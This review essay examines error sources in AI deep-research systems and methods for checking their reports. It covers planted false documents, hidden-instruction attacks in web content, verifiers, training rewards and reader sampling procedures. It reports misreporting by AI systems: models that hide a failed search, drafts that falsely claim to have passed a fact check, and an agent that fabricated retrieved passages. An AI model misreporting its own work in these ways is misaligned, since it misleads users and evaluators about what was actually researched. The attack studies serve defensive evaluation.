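This is probably because later searches may return pages that contradict an early falsehood or crowd it out. WebThinker also compresses what it reads and edits its report section by section, so it has more chances to lose an early document. If the false document arrives just before writing, there are no later searches to turn up evidence against it.

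Part of the 41-point difference may arise because some mid-research runs never retrieved a planted document. The researchers always added the documents to the last set of results, but during later searches the documents appeared only if they matched a query. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because the systems retrieved a planted document in about 92% of the runs in the previous table.

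This result and the finding by Zhan and colleagues, described earlier, that systems make less use of evidence from later searches can both be true. Zhan and colleagues counted how many passages a system used, while Zhu and colleagues examined whether one document determined the conclusion. A system can ignore most late pages because they repeat what it already has, and still rely on one that offers a precise answer it was missing, as the planted documents did. The two studies also tested different systems.

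Early errors may persist more when the system has already committed to them. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that models had given from memory, replayed them in the conversation, and then gave the models passages containing the right answer. Nvidia's Nemotron was 16.1 percentage points less accurate when the conversation included its own confident wrong answer. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. When this insistence kept gpt-oss from answering correctly, it abstained more often than it repeated the error.

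So a system may be more likely to drop a claim it has read than one it has asserted. That would fit both experiments and the snooker case, in which the agent chose the wrong match early and kept it. But neither study tests the idea directly. A better experiment would plant a falsehood early and its correction late, then reverse the order, and vary whether the system had to write a provisional answer in between.

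Ganguly also found that a correction can fail because the model never reads it. Even when a page known to be relevant was at the top of the search results, the agents often didn't open the source that settled the question. Giving the model the decisive passage directly raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral way of delivering evidence. Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

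### Weak and conflicting sources

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether systems discount weak sources. They kept the false conclusion the same and changed either the document's apparent publisher or its style. For the catalyst question, a high-authority publisher was the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" and a low-authority one was the "Gaussian Software Enthusiasts Forum".

| Planted document | Six open-source setups | Gemini Deep Research |
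|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini mostly rejected papers from low-authority publishers, while the open-source setups still adopted the false conclusion almost half the time. Gemini's caution is useful, but it depends on the publisher's name, which anyone can invent. Zhu and colleagues made up the institutions, so looking up the MIT center should have raised doubts. Gemini still accepted more than half of the papers from publishers with high-authority names like that one.

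The effect of style is harder to interpret. A blog misled the systems more often than a news article from the same publisher, though a careful reader would expect the opposite. The styles also differ in length and detail, and a social media post has room for only a few of the supporting figures. Small differences in the table, such as the three points between high and medium authority, may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same setup gave 61.0% here and 65.5% in the experiment on position in the results.

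The systems could still compare the planted document with real search results, but this doesn't always expose a false claim. Real pages may contradict a false statistic, but nobody writes a page to deny that an invented software feature exists. A system that treats the absence of contradiction as agreement will accept the claim however many pages it reads. It would do better to look for independent confirmation, and to treat the claim as doubtful when a feature supposedly used by 92% of a field appears in only one place.

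Deep-research systems are much better at resisting hidden instructions. OpenAI's Deep Research system card describes tests in which web content included instructions unrelated to the question, such as to answer "hacked" or advertise a website. These attacks worked in 48 of 1,147 attempts before safety training and in 2 of 1,166 afterward. A false market figure is harder to spot than an order to write "hacked" because it looks like any other market figure. The low success rate for hidden instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the same system would handle a false claim.

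### What the defenses achieved

Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow. The first was a paragraph added to the user's question that told the system to treat retrieved information as unverified, support important claims with primary or independent sources, and qualify or omit any it could not support this way. The second was another agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed those that failed the check.

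Without a defense, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. The added paragraph reduced the range to 37–57%, and the checking agent reduced it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, and brought the lowest rate for any model down to 15%. But with Intern-S1-Pro, using both resulted in a rate of 62%, higher than with either defense alone.

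The checking agent searched the same collection as the original system, so it could find the planted documents again. Zhu and colleagues think this may explain the poor result with Intern-S1-Pro. A checker on the open web faces the same problem whenever a falsehood has spread to several pages.

Newer models may handle misleading evidence better. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, on 151 simulated workplace tasks with notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and found no failures. The agents could check the underlying records, so the result may not apply to a research question where the false document is the only source on the point.

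### Made-up references in real papers

A system can encounter false documents even if nobody plants them. An audit of 111 million references estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 citations to works that don't exist. Language models probably produced many of these, although people also garble references. That is about one in 750 of all the references audited, but the rate for 2025 must be higher if the audit also covered earlier years.

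If one in 750 references is to a nonexistent work, a system that opened 50 papers with 40 references each would come across two or three on average. These references probably cluster in careless papers, so most reports would involve none and a few would involve many. If a system copies one into its report, an evaluator will see a fabricated reference and may think the model produced it from memory. The evaluator would need the trajectory to see that the system copied it from a real paper. A nonexistent reference also casts doubt on the sentence that cites it, and a system may repeat that sentence while citing the real paper it came from. The link would then work and the page would support the claim, even though the work originally cited as evidence doesn't exist.

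### When search finds nothing

A search engine almost always returns something, even if none of it answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do if the search tool instead reports that it found no answer. The study took 557 questions from two public sets and used a collection of 21 million passages, after removing those that contained the answers.

When the tool returned ordinary results, two Qwen3 models abstained on an average of 23% of questions with missing answers. When it returned a one-sentence refusal, they abstained on 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate rose from 28% to 57%. Wrong answers fell by almost as much as abstentions rose. Much of these models' apparent tendency to answer instead of abstaining came from a tool that never reported a failure.

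Other agents barely reacted to the refusal. Search-R1, a model trained to search, ignored it and made up retrieved passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and their abstention rate rose by only two points. Answering from memory may be reasonable here, since both question sets are old and public and a strong model may well know the answers. It becomes a problem when the user assumes the answer came from a source.

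The refusals were also unrealistically accurate, because Selvendran knew which passages were missing. A real search tool would have to detect when its results don't contain the answer, and the automatic methods in the study were much worse at this.

### When the search tool is broken

OpenAI's Broken Search Tool evaluation tests whether a model tells the user that it couldn't search. The model receives a task that would normally require searching, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this, even if its answer is correct. OpenAI classes this as a deception test, but a model can fail without falsely claiming that it searched. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't include the tasks or the error message the model sees, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the tool's failure was.

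At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%. When OpenAI instead gave Astra simulated time limits, from four minutes to a year, it failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, which implies a failure rate of about 5% for GPT-6 Sol.

The failure rates depend on the version of the test. When the card first came out, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 10 times as often as Astra, but the ratio rose to almost 50 after what OpenAI called slight updates to the evaluations. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so ChatGPT users may have seen fewer failures. OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna lists a related test, Blocker Deception, alongside this one, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes it.

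This measure matters for any comparison between research and memory, although it isn't a factual error rate. If search fails and the model doesn't mention it, the user gets a single-pass answer but believes it was researched. An evaluator can make the same mistake by recording the answer as a result "with search". GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is high enough that anyone who tested it with search on should check the trajectories to confirm that its searches worked.

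### Reluctance to answer "unknown"

Some questions can't be answered from the evidence even when every tool works. DeepHalluBench includes such questions. The Deep Research system card also covers them through BBQ, the social-bias test mentioned earlier. In a typical ambiguous question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride by phone, and the model has to choose which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The passage doesn't contain that information, so the correct choice is "unknown".

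| Model | Right on ambiguous questions | Right on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 72% |
| o1-preview | 63% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 88% | 94% |
| o1 | 96% | 93% |
| Deep Research | 63% | 95% |

Deep Research picked one of the two people in 37% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have been too cautious, since it did much worse when the passage contained the answer. But o1 did well on both kinds of question, so a model doesn't have to guess on ambiguous questions to do well on clear ones.

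The guesses often followed a stereotype. In the table in OpenAI's system card, 34% of Deep Research's guesses went against the stereotype, but the card's text gives 66%. One of these figures is presumably the share that followed it. Either way, Deep Research gave a stereotyped answer to between 13% and 24% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4o did so on at most 3%. The passages didn't contain the answers, so Deep Research apparently relied on associations from its training.

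BBQ is only indirect evidence about research, because it supplies a short passage and a list of choices that includes "unknown". The model doesn't have to search, decide when to stop or say in its own words that it couldn't find the answer. The questions also concern stereotypes, which may lead a model to guess more often than a missing sales figure would. Browsing probably isn't the cause of the low score, because o1-preview, which wasn't built for browsing, also scored 63%.

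The PersonQA results described earlier are more direct evidence, because Deep Research could search for those answers and still almost never abstained. Both tests used the February 2025 version, so the current product may behave differently.

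## Lowering the error rate and checking a report before use

Errors enter a report at different steps, so a fix for one kind can leave another in place. Developers can check findings during the research, check the draft afterward, restrict what the writing model may use, change what training rewards, or run the whole system several times. These methods reduce errors, but so far enough remain that readers still have to check any report that matters.

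### Checking findings before later steps use them

One test question asks how old the U.S. president's wife was at the signing of the Camp David Accords. A system that takes the president to be Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter can look up the wrong woman's birthday, subtract correctly, and give a well-sourced wrong answer. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, built a research system that tries to stop this kind of propagation:

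1. A planning agent splits the question into sub-questions and records which ones depend on which.
2. A research agent looks for the answer to one sub-question and submits it with supporting passages.
3. A verifier decides whether the passages support the answer and whether they rule out plausible alternatives.
4. If the answer fails, the verifier explains what is missing and the research agent tries again, up to five times.
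5. Accepted answers go into a shared file, and later sub-questions draw on them.

Turali and colleagues ran the system with and without the verifier and its related evidence checks to measure the effect. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. FRAMES requires combining facts from several pages, and many MoNaCo questions have lists as answers.

| Test | Score without checks | Score with checks | Median input tokens per question, without and with |
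|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.3% | 73.3% | 453,000 and 1,042,000 |
| FRAMES | 69.5% | 79.5% | 35,000 and 125,000 |
| MoNaCo | 51.7% | 58.3% | 47,000 and 288,000 |

The verifier used only about 3% of the input tokens on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the extra token use came from the research that followed its rejections. Of 101 answers that it accepted after an earlier rejection, 40 had a new value and 37 had the same value with different sources.

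More retries didn't always help. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 67.3% with one retry to 72.0% with two and 73.3% with five, then fell to 66.0% with ten. An imperfect verifier may explain the drop. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, a research agent that submits ten wrong answers has a 65% chance of having at least one accepted ($1 - 0.9^{10}$).

All the agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so a verifier can be useful even when it shares the researcher's model. Giving the verifier a narrow question and the relevant passages probably helps more than a general request to look for mistakes. But the verifier can't check a sub-question that the planner never wrote, and it will accept a false answer if the passage is false. The tests also have short answers, so they don't measure how many false sentences the same checks would remove from a long report.

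### Checking the finished draft

Chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2024, is an early method for checking a draft after it is written. The model writes a draft, writes separate questions about the facts in it, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft. Answering from memory can expose an inconsistency, but it can't correct a fact the model has learned wrongly.

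*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added search to this idea. Its program, DeepVerifier, summarizes the trajectory, looks for behavior that often leads to errors, and writes a few small questions, such as whether a particular source contains a particular claim. An agent searches for the answers, and a judge then accepts or rejects the original result.

The published percentages match a test on 90 answers, 42 of them wrong. DeepVerifier, which breaks the check into small questions, rejected 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the 48 right ones. An agent that judged each answer as a whole rejected 20 wrong answers and 3 right ones, and a judge that couldn't search rejected only 6 wrong ones. Using small questions therefore caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. When the research agent used DeepVerifier's feedback to try again, accuracy rose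 by 8–11% on difficult parts of GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and by 3–6% on XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search test.

Fact-checking a long draft can turn up many mistakes. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, reports that a separate fact-checking agent found 9 to 25 problems in each of 11 draft reports. Most were minor, such as wrong line numbers, but ten of the drafts had at least one major problem. Some drafts stated that they had already passed the fact check.

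The check and the revision have to use new evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model with access to tools made 33 unsupported claims in 512 trials. It corrected all 33 after receiving evidence against them and none after a response that contained no information.

Simply asking a deep-research system to improve its report can make its citations less reliable. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told five systems to reflect on and revise their reports. For the four that give citations, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell on every set of questions, by 2 to 67 percentage points. Perplexity's system had the largest drops, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

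Specific feedback also caused damage. When Chen, Li and colleagues pointed out one missing item, the systems usually added it but lost or weakened about 31% of the items they had already covered. When a separate model revised the reports from OpenAI's product, this loss fell from 30% to 11%, but the share of supported citations fell by 30 points, compared with 22 when the product revised its own reports. A user who asks for changes should keep the original and check the citations again.

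Verifiers detect some kinds of errors more reliably than others. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel reviewed suspected errors in AI-written medical notes and confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements, but only 6% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can spot a wrong dose by comparing the note with the transcript, but identifying an omission also requires judging what belonged in the note.

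Even claims that pass a verifier can be slightly wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found five errors, none of them an outright invention. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The paper estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

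Disagreement from a second model would have been a useful warning of errors. Of the reviewed claims that the second model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen claims. A developer could send disputed claims to a person instead of letting one model decide. But a second model that searches the same pages can repeat the first one's mistake, which may have happened with the checking agent that Zhu and colleagues tested.

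Checks at different stages can complement each other. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system for financial questions that has a check between drafting and review and a final audit. Removing the final audit lowered a score for faithfulness to the evidence from 0.889 to 0.845, and removing the earlier check lowered it to 0.857. Each check helped even with the other in place, though both effects were small.

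### Writing only from stored passages

A stricter approach is to limit the report to evidence the system has saved. The research agents store short passages with their sources, and the writing model must attach a passage to each claim. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing model tags every claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment's log or a cited paper. A program compares numbers with the log and drops claims tagged as unsourced. *FinNextAssist* (2026) allows at most two rounds of revision for a financial report, then marks anything still unverified as unsupported instead of filling the gap with a plausible figure.

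This approach mainly addresses unsupported claims, including those that come from the model's memory. The saved passages can also reduce misreading, because the writer doesn't have to find the evidence again in dozens of full pages. When *Mind2Report* (2026) gave the writing model raw web content instead of filtered evidence, its hallucination score rose from 6.12 to 13.55. That experiment tested only the filtering, so it doesn't show how much a ban on unsourced claims would achieve.

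Checking sentences against saved passages takes extra processing and removes some true content. The system deletes a correct sentence if it never saved a passage to support it, and a saved passage may lack a qualification that appears in the next paragraph of the page. The check can also be shallow. *ScientistOne* judges citations only against the cited paper's abstract, which often omits details that a claim depends on. If a saved passage is false, a report that follows it will repeat the error.

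### Rewarding accuracy during training

Developers can also train the model to make fewer false claims in the first place. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with a small Llama model that answers from memory. During training, a separate system splits each answer into claims and uses Google search results to check them. If it finds $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the reward is

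$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and overall quality.

The second term matters because a model can raise its accuracy by saying less. Suppose one answer has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 20 out of 25. On the accuracy term alone, the shorter answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.77. With the second term added at $\lambda = 0.1$, the longer one scores higher, 1.07 to 1.05. The table shows results for models the researchers trained with different rewards and tested on six sets of questions. The last column is how often a grader preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

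| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

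The model with the highest accuracy gave the least useful answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then added many correct facts about immigration law. The last row shows a different problem, with almost the same error rate per claim as the row above but about six more unsupported claims per answer, because each answer makes more claims.

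The training needed a lot of computing power. The original checker took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow when training requires thousands of answers. Running its steps in parallel, with 32 specialized processors used only for checking, reduced this to under five seconds. The model may also have learned patterns specific to the checker along with the facts, although the researchers used different checking models for training and for the final test.

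For deep-research systems, developers also reward citation support. In *DR Tulu*, a grader gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited passages fully support it, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needed a source and 1 if it didn't, so the model can't improve its score by removing citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts this reward.

A citation reward can penalize misattribution and missing citations, but not a claim copied accurately from a false page. The training described in *Thomson* (2026) also compares claims with one another, which could reveal a false source if another source contradicts it. StepFun instead trained its model on examples of fact-checking, in which agents split a paragraph into points, searched several sources for each, and judged whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or left it doubtful.

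### Running the research several times

If a system makes a random error in one run, it may get the same point right in the next. Comparing independent runs can expose such errors, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs.

Turali and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus with SLEUTH, a rival research system. Single runs averaged 55.5% accuracy, and taking the most common answer from eight runs raised that to 64.7%. One run of their own system with its verifier scored 73.3% and used slightly less computation than the eight SLEUTH runs.

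All eight runs failed on 30% of the questions. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every question, all eight would have failed on only about 0.15% ($0.445^8$). Some questions are much harder than others, and repeated runs use the same model and often find the same pages. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence on a difficult question, and even weaker when every run finds the same false page.

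Voting works for short answers but is hard to apply to long reports, because two reports on the same question will contain different claims. A reader with two reports can still compare the claims that matter most. This is more useful when the reports come from different companies' products, which are less likely to share a model and a search index. If the reports disagree, at least one is wrong or they are measuring different things, and the reader knows which claims to check.

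### How often people check

Most users don't open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Even with ChatGPT, where engagement was highest, the students clicked on references only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

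Logs from a much larger group of researchers look similar. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, writes literature summaries with citations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users opened a cited paper's page from about 4% of the reports that a model had graded low quality and 5.5% of those it had graded high quality. Asta also displays short excerpts from its sources, so some users may have checked a claim without opening the paper. Users clicked on these excerpts 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first.

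Even people with a professional incentive to check sources don't always do so. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

Checking everything in a report can take hours, so a reader has to choose what to check. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), a typical Asta report has about 75 citations and takes two or three minutes to generate. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it about ten. At those rates, checking 75 citations would take between 2.5 and 12.5 hours. Huang and colleagues found that technical claims can take far longer.

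### A procedure for the reader

**1. Listing the claims that the decision depends on.** The list should include any claim that would change the reader's decision if it were false, even if the report gives no citation for it. For a city deciding whether to allow rental e-scooters, that might include the change in injuries in comparable cities, but not the year the first rental company was founded. The list is usually short, even for a long report.

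**2. Open the source for each one and find the supporting sentence.** A working link can lead to a page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. Illingworth suggests asking the model to quote the exact sentence behind each claim and to mark any claim it can't source. This saves time, but the model can invent a quotation, so the reader still has to find the sentence on the page.

People's writing can fail this test too. For *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the researchers required an exact quotation for every quantitative claim in a set of criteria they had written. Five of the 15 claims in their first draft failed. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence.

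**3. Numbers, dates and qualifications.** The reader should compare these with the cited source, along with the units, the group studied and the period covered, and check whether the source found a cause or only a correlation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives the example of a report that dated the closing of a UK investigation into Amazon's marketplace to February 2024. The cited government page was real and concerned the right case, but it gave the closing date as 3 November. In Illingworth's experience, current models rarely invent references but often overstate what their sources claim.

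**4. Finding a second, independent source.** Two articles based on one press release count as one source. The best approach is to trace a figure to whoever first measured it, then look for someone else who measured the same thing.

**5. One new search may find what the report missed.** Opening the report's links can't reveal an omission. The new search should include words that aren't in the report, such as "recall" with a product's name or "failed replication" with a study's name. It should also cover the most recent months.

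*DealsFlow* (2026) shows why both kinds of check are necessary. Two reviewers examined 20 AI-written reports on possible startup investments. The cited sources fully supported 84.2% of the 240 claims the reviewers rated, but 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. The reviewers also found nine important issues that the reports had left out.

**6. Checking a random sample of the remaining claims** gives an idea of how far to trust them, which matters if the reader plans to reuse the report or pass it on. Steps 1 to 5 are meant to catch errors that could affect the decision.

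Correcting errors by hand is safer than asking the system for a new version, because a rewrite can damage parts that were right.

### What a sample can show

To take a sample, the reader numbers the remaining claims, uses a random number generator to pick $n$ of them, and checks each one. If $k$ are wrong, the estimated error rate per claim is $k/n$. With 2 errors in 50 claims, the estimate is 4%.

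The uncertainty is large. The standard exact interval runs from the lowest error rate at which 2 or more errors would still be reasonably likely to the highest at which 2 or fewer would be. For a 95% interval, "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 2.5%. The upper end $p$ solves

$$(1-p)^{50} + 50\,p\,(1-p)^{49} + 1225\,p^2(1-p)^{48} = 0.025$$

which gives about 14%. The lower end is about 0.5%. So the report could have one error in 200 claims or one in seven.

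A report may still contain errors even if a sample of its claims has none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 60 claims is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%, so an error rate of nearly 5% is still possible. The upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of $n$ claims is roughly $3/n$.

These formulas assume that the sample is a small fraction of the report's claims. A sample that covers much of the report puts a tighter limit on the number of errors. If a report has 150 claims and a random 60 are all correct, the other 90 probably contain no more than 5 errors, at the same 95% level.

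Checking a small sample of claims is much more useful for detecting a bad report than for confirming a good one. If 20% of the claims are wrong, ten random checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one error, and at two minutes each they take 20 minutes. If 2% are wrong, ten checks will find no errors 82% of the time. Finding no errors in ten checks therefore makes a terrible report unlikely, but doesn't show whether the report is excellent or mediocre.

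The claims have to be drawn at random because a reader who picks suspicious ones will overestimate the error rate, and a reader who picks ones with convenient links will probably underestimate it. In the cardiology study, the percentages match 3 errors among 11 disputed claims and 2 among 89 random ones, so checking only the disputed claims would have suggested that more than a quarter of all claims were wrong. Pooling all 100 gives 5%, which is still higher than the paper's 3.2% estimate because disputed claims were overrepresented. The decision-critical claims from step 1 aren't drawn at random either, so they shouldn't count toward the estimate.

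If errors cluster, an error rate estimated from a random sample will be more uncertain than the formula suggests. After finding an error, the reader should check the other claims that cite the same source. The reader needs to decide in advance whether an unsupported but true claim counts as an error. The result also depends on how accurately the reader checks each claim, and Huang and colleagues' test with planted errors showed that even specialists find this difficult.

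### When a quick search is better

A deep-research report covers more than a search-augmented answer but gives the reader more to check. If a report has eight claims that a decision depends on, checking them at ten minutes each, including a second source, takes 80 minutes. Checking a sample of 30 other claims adds an hour, and searching for omissions adds perhaps ten minutes, for a total of two and a half hours. A short answer with three claims takes half an hour to check completely at ten minutes per claim.

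A short answer is therefore better when one page is likely to state the fact plainly, such as a drug's approval date or a company's revenue last year. Ordinary search already gets most such questions right, and further research can make a right answer worse. A short answer is also better when the reader has time to check only a few claims, because they couldn't safely use the other 140 claims in a long report.

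Extra research is more valuable on hard questions. On the easiest third of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, Turali and colleagues' system scored 92% and SLEUTH scored 86%. On the hardest third, they scored 52% and 28%. Both systems search repeatedly, but Turali and colleagues' system used about seven times as much computation. That is hard to justify for a six-point gain on the easiest questions, but much easier to justify for a 24-point gain on the hardest.

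Deep research also makes sense when the reader doesn't yet know which questions to ask, or when missing an option would be worse than spending a few hours checking. Even then, ordinary search with a strong model may be enough, since Claude Opus 5 with web search covered more than the dedicated products in *DRBench Pro*. A reader who mainly wants coverage can treat the report as a list of leads, then run a separate quick search for each one that matters.
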